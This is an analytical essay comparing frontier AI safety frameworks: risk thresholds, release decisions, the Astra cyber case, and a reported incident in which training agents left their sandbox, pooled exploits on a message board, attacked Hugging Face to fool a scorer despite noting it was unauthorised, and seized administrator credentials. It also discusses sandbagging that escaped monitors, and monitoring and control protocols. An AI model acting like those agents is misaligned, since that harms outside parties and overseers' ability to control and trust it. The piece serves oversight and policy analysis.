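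Thezvi objected that replication is worrying enough even when it isn't tied to a particular crime, and cited RepliBench, a new benchmark, as a sign that models were already close to it. A benchmark can show that a model is able to copy itself and obtain resources, but not what the model would do next, which OpenAI's criteria require. OpenAI lists "Convert Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to a Tracked Category" as its potential response. If OpenAI waits until a model has the ability, it will be writing the threshold under the pressure that advance rules are supposed to avoid.

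Meta uses almost the same criteria as OpenAI, but it sets thresholds for loss of control without trying to predict the final catastrophe. A model reaches them if it could defeat the means of control, either by behaving differently when it recognises a test or by evading or disabling its monitors. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. These abilities closely resemble sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which have no thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The two companies' lists differ largely because Meta treats loss of control as the outcome to prevent, while OpenAI looks for the harm that comes after it. Meta still lists replication among the emerging risks.

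By May 2026, OpenAI had written something similar for its legal framework. The highest of its exploratory tiers for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". The company had thus provisionally described a level for something close to replication, about a year after deciding that the subject wasn't ready for one.

Even a very dangerous kind of harm can go without a release threshold because the science is young. A serious argument for this is that a company's promise to act at a threshold it can't detect is worth little and may give false reassurance. But OpenAI also acts when it can't measure with confidence. It restricted work on GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, nearly a month before concluding that the model had.

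A company that applied the same caution to nuclear risks might have to treat every strong model as a nuclear danger, because testers who can't check nuclear advice can't rule much out. This would be less of a problem for replication, where some tests exist. A deadline for developing better tests would help in both cases. OpenAI promises to invest in them and to review each category periodically, but it sets no date.

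### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic choose

Google DeepMind starts with a wide range of risks, using its own lists, its staff's expertise and outside research, and decides which could be significant or severe. It traces the main paths to harm and sets capability levels only for those risks. It doesn't require a harm to be new, sudden or easy to measure.

This method lets a company write a threshold before it is sure how to apply it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind published two levels for misaligned models "for illustration only", with no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. One described a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. In April 2026, the company made that description a Tracked Capability Level, almost unchanged, and added a process for assessing and accepting the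 risk. It had been exploring levels of this kind since February 2025, about fourteen months earlier.

Google DeepMind doesn't explain how likely or severe a risk must be to get on its list, so outsiders have little basis for objecting when one is missing. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

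Anthropic discloses even less about how it selects harms. It lists its chosen threat models but publishes no test for choosing them. Anthropic believes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", but those are principles for a whole policy and don't determine whether a particular harm belongs in it. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, flexibility is the rewritten policy's fundamental design principle. That flexibility allowed Anthropic to include sabotage by misaligned models without first showing that anyone could measure the risk well, and to leave cyberattacks out of its table without saying which test they had failed.

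When a harm has no threshold, a critic can at least ask which of OpenAI's criteria it fails to meet. Persuasion is the best test case because OpenAI once had thresholds for it.

### Persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI rated persuasion on a four-step scale. A model was "low" if its writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and "medium" if it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A "high" model would be as effective as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and a "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI feared that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy.

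OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Its recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when it removed the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. A model rated one level higher would therefore have needed safeguards that brought its rating back down to medium. Nothing published shows that OpenAI removed the category for this reason, and it abolished the low and medium ratings for every category at the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not the company's only safety work.

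OpenAI explained in a single paragraph why it concluded that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It was supporting state bills on labelling AI-made content, and it sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for showing where digital content came from.

OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed to meet. Measurability is a weak explanation, since OpenAI had rated models for persuasion under its first framework. It could reply that those tests measured how convincing a text was, which is very different from whether a model could help steal an election. Severity is a better explanation, because a stolen election has no obvious death toll. But one plausible scenario is enough to meet that criterion, and a campaign that led to mass violence could kill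 thousands. The "net new" criterion hardly excludes persuasion either, since a model can cheaply hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters.

That leaves the fifth criterion, which thezvi thought was the only technical explanation for leaving persuasion out. Opinions usually change slowly, and people can change them back. He granted that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out, but he objected that persuasion may not stay that kind of harm. People who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result, and a model at the old critical level could convince its own testers that it was harmless. Like self-improvement, then, persuasion is a harm that people could repair early but perhaps not late. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether such harms meet the criterion, yet OpenAI tracks self-improvement and not persuasion.

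The argument works better for the old critical level than for the ones below it. When a model is only as persuasive as a good columnist, opponents can answer it and voters can hear both sides. Other critics of OpenAI's framework were less troubled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the removal of persuasion right in a footnote, but expresses some worry about models that manipulate or deceive. The 2023 persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and both appear in the definitions of Research Categories. But the ability to change people's beliefs on a large scale didn't even become a Research Category, so OpenAI's promise to develop threat models and tests doesn't cover it.

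Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues said the threshold built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative described a new set of tests, some with human participants.

The threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old category in one respect, because it concerns changes in people's beliefs and behaviour that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", whereas OpenAI had also counted fixed text that people pass around. Heron's letters against the candidate for mayor would have fallen under OpenAI's old category but probably wouldn't fall under Google DeepMind's threshold, since the people reading them never talked to Heron.

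Google DeepMind accepts much of the reasoning that seems to lie behind OpenAI's decision. It notes that manipulation would cause harm at a "lower velocity" and that society has workable defences. But it uses these points only to argue against costly measures to protect the model weights, and it keeps its threshold for manipulation. The points have not visibly lowered the level of security it recommends for manipulation, which is the same as for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company raised all three levels together in April 2026.

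Some forms of manipulation can also get a threshold by being classified as another kind of risk. Meta includes large-scale fraud among its cybersecurity risks, where AI chooses victims, gains their trust over time and takes their money. The total harm would come from many separate crimes, but each victim loses the money immediately and a bank can add up the losses, whereas changed votes are hard to count.

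OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. It estimates the probability and severity of the other risks the framework covers, but says it is "still in the early stages" of an approach to this one. OpenAI had published a four-step scale for persuasion two and a half years earlier.

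## From test results to a release decision

Once a harm has a release threshold, a company must judge whether each new model has reached it and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI writes a separate report on each question. Google DeepMind sets alerts below its thresholds and requires a fuller argument as the danger rises. Anthropic used to require a fixed set of safeguards at each threshold. Since February 2026, it has instead published regular assessments of its overall risk and addressed its strictest demands to the whole industry.

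### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI applies its framework only to deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no earlier safeguards report covers. These include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that greatly advances what its systems can do, even if only employees will use the agent. They also include some changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them. A smaller model made from one that fell short of the High threshold is usually exempt.

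Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go into a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study. The scores don't bind the group, which weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can decide, for example, that a model that met an indicative threshold hasn't reached High or Critical.

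If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and the level of performance required. For misuse, they can argue that users won't be able to get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors will catch misusers before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The safeguards report presents this evidence and the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place).

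OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero, but someone with a good jailbreak could still get the answers.

The advisory group then makes a recommendation, which it tries to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group. Only the board can reverse that decision. Company leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled the group would have trouble hiding it from them.

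### Google DeepMind's alerts and levels

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its early warning tests. The more models improve between rounds of testing, the lower these thresholds need to be. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 80, and scores usually rise by 15 points from one round to the next. With an alert at 75, a model could score 74 in one round without triggering it and reach 89 by the next. With an alert at 60, a model that scored 59 would reach about 74 by the next round, which is still below 80.

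After an alert, the company assesses the residual risk. If the model has reached only a Tracked Capability Level, the lower tier for significant harm, the company then decides whether to accept that risk. At a Critical Capability Level, staff must also write a safety case for the governance body to review.

A safety case is harder to produce than an assessment because staff have to show that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers can reject it for leaving a route to harm unexamined, even if nobody has found a problem there. The lower level gives the company a formal reason to act on models it could previously have treated as below its thresholds, but outsiders still can't tell from it how much significant harm the company is willing to accept.

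### Anthropic's redesign

Until February 2026, Anthropic's process resembled OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards required once a model reached the matching threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for them.

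The rewritten policy uses these levels to describe current protections but doesn't specify future ones. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, what protections it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. It also publishes a roadmap of safety work whose goals it can miss or revise without breaking the policy. The strictest requirements have become recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them if its competitors won't.

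Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the listed safeguards existed. Now they have to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, given what other companies are doing.

The February policy kept a promise to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race to build advanced AI and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. The promise therefore covers the case in which delay is easiest, since a company with a clear lead has the least to lose by waiting. If two or three companies are level, as they often are, none of them has to consider itself the leader.

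Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a rule with a sharp line hard to apply. Some of the safeguards it would need later, such as security that could keep out the most capable governments, may be more than any single company can achieve.

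Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, thought the change was understandable but worried about losing fixed thresholds. Without them, danger can build up gradually and may never set off an alarm. Another objection is that a rule that lapses when competitors press ahead fails under the most predictable pressure, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023.

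The objection about competition is strong, but it doesn't show that the old policy would have worked better. A company that thinks stopping would make the world less safe will probably rewrite its rule before it obeys it. Under the new policy, outsiders can at least see in advance how Anthropic would reason. They can also examine the argument in a Risk Report, whereas a finding that a model needs ASL-3 gives them little more than a label. But a broken promise to weigh risks is much harder to detect than a broken promise to stop.

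### The wording of the thresholds

The table compares the thresholds in the three areas that at least two of the companies share.

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat. Critical: help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or a model that does all the work itself | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons; a separate threshold for novel weapons |
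| Cyberattacks | High: automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Critical: working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No threshold in the voluntary policy |
| AI research | High: equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, or progress at five times the 2024 rate | Greatly faster AI progress, or automation of a research team's work | Automation or dramatic acceleration of the work of large, leading research teams |

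OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds describe the harm that would result. OpenAI's wording is easier to test because testers can give the model a well-protected system and see whether it gets in. To apply Google DeepMind's wording, they must also estimate how many people would try such an attack, how many would succeed with the model's help, and how much damage they would do. But Google DeepMind's wording is closer to people's main concern, which is harm. If every hospital improved its defences, a model with the same skills would add less expected harm, and Google DeepMind could account for that without rewriting the threshold.

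In OpenAI's framework, High and Critical differ in the kind of risk as well as the level of ability. High covers models that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". For example, a novice who makes a known pathogen is using an existing route, while an expert who designs a pathogen that no vaccine maker has seen before is using a new one.

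The safeguards required at High also vary by area. For biology, OpenAI lists security controls and protections against misuse before outside release. For cyberattacks, it adds protections against the model's own misbehaviour if employees use the model on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development in all three areas until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

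### What a test can show

A model that passes a well-made test can do the task, but one that fails might still succeed for someone with better instructions, better tools or more patience. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in the world.

One reason is that even a low success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to break into a system and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would almost certainly get in at least once. Attackers can also spend months building software around the model, or combine it with tools that didn't exist at the time of testing.

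Companies try to close the gap by testing the model at its most capable. METR lists this among the common elements of the industry's policies. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best supporting software available, and it may also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights.

The biology results for GPT-6 Astra show how much judgement is still needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold. For three of them, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at about the level of an expert in the top fifth. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), it set the threshold at the score of the experts' most common answers.

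| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the test of tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted its refusals on 16 of the 60 questions as correct answers. The adjustment is reasonable, since a model that refuses a question may well know the answer, but it can also let a model pass when it doesn't know enough of the answers. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones and is considering retiring them.

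The threshold is about help for novices, but none of these four tests involves a novice trying to make anything. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles and tests whether the model has that skill. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies might later change its mind.

OpenAI had less trouble deciding that Astra was not Critical in biology. Astra fell short in all four tests for that level. In one, it predicted how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would package their genetic material. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. In another, it predicted which of several bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, and scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose the thresholds for the three newest tests with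 the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set.

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead broke in using a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI suspects that this kind of recall inflated the score. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

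If a model deliberately underperformed in capability tests, its low scores would not be evidence of safety. OpenAI disclosed at Astra's release that its monitors failed to detect deliberate underperformance when its testers pushed the model to do it. The company hasn't reported that Astra did this unprompted in its capability tests. Under its framework, OpenAI can either find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or assume the model has the highest ability it might plausibly have.

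### What "cannot rule out" does to a decision

A company can wait for proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or it can add them unless there is proof that the model isn't dangerous. OpenAI took the second approach when it announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of ability. Under this approach, an uncertain result leads to safeguards, and staff who want fewer restrictions have to produce the evidence.

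Taken literally, though, the phrase would put every strong model over every threshold, because test results only set a lower bound on a model's capability and can't rule out a higher level. OpenAI accepted four failed tests as sufficient in biology, even though they don't strictly exclude a Critical level there. It didn't accept its early results on cyberattacks, because those were strong. Applying the phrase therefore requires judging how close a model is to the threshold, and OpenAI publishes no rule for deciding when a model is too close.

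Reviewers outside the company have to make the same judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked at the biology results for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. He doubted that the model deserved the Critical label for biology but wasn't confident that it didn't (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). He would have worried more if OpenAI hadn't already rated the model Critical for cyberattacks.

Precaution takes little extra work when the safeguards already exist. OpenAI had protected earlier models against biological misuse, so treating Astra as High mostly meant keeping and improving those safeguards. The company has also taken a precautionary approach before testing a model. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High for cyberattacks. Its models' success rate in hacking competitions had risen from 27% in August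 2025 to 76% in November.

At the Critical level, the same precaution could stop a company's most important project, so its staff have a strong reason to wait for a definite answer before applying the label. But the label is most useful before then, because a model that can break into protected systems is dangerous even while the company is still confirming that it can.

### Exceptions

A company can let a small group use a model before the general public. Google DeepMind requires its safety case review before general availability, so the company can release a model to trusted testers earlier. OpenAI's framework has no such exemption, but the company can argue in a safeguards report that the people with access won't cause the harm. This lets OpenAI give separate versions of the same model to different groups of people.

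A model's test results can vary widely depending on the safeguards in place. OpenAI tested Astra on requests to write programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Defenders use such programs to find out how serious a flaw is, and attackers use them to get in. Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers.

Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems, and testers may find jailbreaks that the company missed. But this argument holds only if the trusted person is the one using the account. OpenAI plans for the threat of stolen accounts and requires individual members of the programme to use stronger account security.

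OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another company releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. The reason is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. If terrorists can get full instructions from a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will prevent fewer attacks. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

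These conditions are fairly strict, and the last one prevents OpenAI from matching the worst company in the field. But if every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could gradually lower their standards until they were only slightly better than the least careful one. The reasoning also assumes that attackers can easily switch to the other model, but some won't know about it or can't get access to it, and some will do better with two models than with one.

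Whenever the advisory group judges a set of safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight it gave this risk. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make a release easier even if OpenAI never invokes the clause, which comes with conditions.

Google DeepMind accepts that publishing a model's weights can be right where the benefits outweigh the risks. This is a looser test than a safety case, since a large enough benefit could justify a risk that the company would otherwise find too high. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a company's own service doesn't permit, but Google DeepMind can no longer monitor users. OpenAI treats publishing weights as a change that can make its existing reports obsolete, so the model has to go through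 the process again.

### Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. After several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day.

Version 2 of the framework described safeguards only for High models and said that OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified stronger ones. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so.

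OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards in place, as its framework required. The framework requires extra safeguards even for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. It prescribes a halt for Critical models, and on 7 August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was one.

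Other pauses that summer were a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well) for two weeks. On 18 August, it still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and a significant number of Astra's other training jobs and tests were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems.

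According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The new requirements addressed the risk that a malicious user could direct Astra to attack a well-protected system and the risk that Astra could carry out an attack nobody had asked for. Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its test environments and restricted its network access. Employees could use a new version widely only after it had passed behavioural tests and gone through a period of restricted use.

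OpenAI also began to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more attempts to misuse it. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Four private firms that tested the complete system found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks in its own searches, and added protections against them.

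The evidence that Astra was Critical came partly from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave it a goal but did not share their expertise. In one test, it had to break into a widely used web browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. They told Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

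An outside tester, the security firm Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies for attacking hardened targets, but doesn't define "many" or "hardened". OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short and avoid the label, but it chose the more cautious reading.

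On 1 September, OpenAI announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that paying users and software developers would get access within days. A small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its protections might also block harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

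The release came 27 days after the first warning. According to OpenAI, the halt rule never applied because the company had already specified the safeguards by the time it declared the model Critical. A stricter reader would say that Astra's abilities didn't change on 1 September, so the halt should have begun on 7 August. The framework lets OpenAI choose when to make the formal finding, and a company that can finish its safeguards before then will never have to stop. The safeguards did come before the release, as the threshold is meant to ensure, but the halt rule remains untested.

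It is also unclear what standard OpenAI would apply to the next Critical model. OpenAI has described the measures it took and stated what the safeguards must achieve, for instance that they must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to attack hardened systems. It has not published how well the safeguards must work to count as robust. Its internal safeguards report may contain that standard, but OpenAI has released a summary rather than the report itself.

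OpenAI's rewritten framework might have settled this. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it planned to rewrite the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company no longer thought the old document fitted the systems it was building. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections during research, internal use and public release. But it does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

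Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using the old levels. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still divides tests into those for High and those for Critical. OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyberattacks and released them. Astra was also the first model it had released to the public at High for AI self-improvement. The next level in that area is Critical, at which version 2 still requires a halt.

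## Checks that apply before any release

Most requirements in the three frameworks take effect at release, because most of the listed dangers come from outsiders who misuse a model. But a model's weights can be stolen before its release, and a model can do harm during training or testing. If employees rely on the model, it can have the chance to sabotage later models. It can also speed up AI research inside the company so much that people can no longer supervise the results.

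### Why release is too late for some risks

A model can be stolen as soon as the company saves the first copy, so delaying its release doesn't prevent theft. If the company tests the model for three months before release, a thief who breaks in during the first week has it long before any customer does. The stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the released version, because the company may not yet have trained it to refuse harmful requests.

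Training and testing are risky because in both the model runs code, uses tools and receives a score for the result. To find out how well it can hack, testers also have to remove some of its safeguards, so it may make its strongest attempts to break into systems while those safeguards are off. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it ran its tests in July 2026 with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

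Sabotage becomes possible once employees use a model to build the next one. Anthropic worries that such a model could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. Anthropic's table lists "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends partly on usage, because the model must have extensive access to sensitive assets and people must rely on it heavily. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold by giving the same model more access.

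When a model is dangerous because it can automate AI research, its main user is the company that made it. The company could get most of the benefit, and incur most of the risk, without selling the model to anyone. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is a likely reason. If effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

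Faster research also makes every other threshold harder to apply. In the earlier example of Google DeepMind's alerts, an alert at 60 came in time because scores rose by 15 points between rounds. At twice that rate, a model that scored 59, just below the alert, would reach 89 by the next round, past the dangerous score of 80.

### What the frameworks require at this stage

OpenAI requires security controls during development once a model reaches High, in addition to the development safeguards it requires at Critical. A model that reaches High for cyberattacks also needs protections against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. This is because a model that can hack and work for a long time without direction might get around OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computers that limit what a model can affect), and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all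 the other risks.

For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users, only before external release. For risks from AI research or misalignment, it also requires them before high-risk internal deployment. Neither requirement applies to further development. Google DeepMind assesses the security of the model's weights separately, and that assessment does apply to further development.

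The exemption makes sense for misuse, since a terrorist can't use a model that only employees can reach. It is harder to defend for misalignment. A model that attacks someone during a test can do as much damage as one that attacks someone while helping an employee, but the test would probably count as development. Google DeepMind can still add safeguards earlier, and says it does so where appropriate.

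Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risk, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue that even an insider with full access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe.

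An analysis that appears within 30 days lets outsiders learn about a model they would otherwise know nothing about. But it sets no conditions on internal use, and a model can do a great deal in 30 days.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names one of them, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, as the main driver of the incident. During training, many copies of a model work as agents on separate tasks. These agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal software service and reach the internet through it.

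OpenAI then tested the model's hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on tasks like these turned to the message board for help, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198.

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents escaped their test environment again and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate that week. The two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had used the board and sent 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About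 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to find the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks properly, but they expected the scorer to notice and wanted to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but continued.

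When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. It connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after a monitoring alert the day before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and others reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the tests could continue.

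The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. On 19 July another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, used material earlier agents had left to give itself an administrator's credentials.

No release threshold could have prevented the incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It had not applied those guardrails to the test of hacking ability.

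The danger was on OpenAI's list, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattacks. But it tied the protection against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment, and it is unclear whether a test with more than a thousand agents counted. No employee was using the agents for work, which suggests that it didn't. Yet the agents had a great deal of computing power and a connection to systems that other teams shared, and these are what make large-scale deployment dangerous.

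A related problem is that if-then rules can trigger safeguards too late, because a company learns whether a model can hack by letting it try. Safeguards that depend on the result won't be in place during the riskiest test unless the company assumes beforehand that the new model is at least as capable as the last one.

The agents also pooled their discoveries, whereas testers usually estimate a model's ability from separate attempts. If one agent in a thousand finds a way out and can share it with the others, the success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of the danger.

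The break-in came nowhere near causing thousands of deaths, and a defender of the frameworks could argue that they exist to prevent severe harm. The staff on call also misjudged the June alert, a failure of ordinary incident response that no threshold would have prevented. But the damage stayed small partly because of the goal the agents happened to be pursuing, and Forlini points out that a bank or a hospital would have been a worse target. In the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios.

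### What OpenAI changed

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided job by job what could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs. By 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. Because the rule uses an existing model as its reference point, OpenAI can apply it before testing a new model against a formal threshold.

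OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case of the kind Google DeepMind reviews before a launch, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

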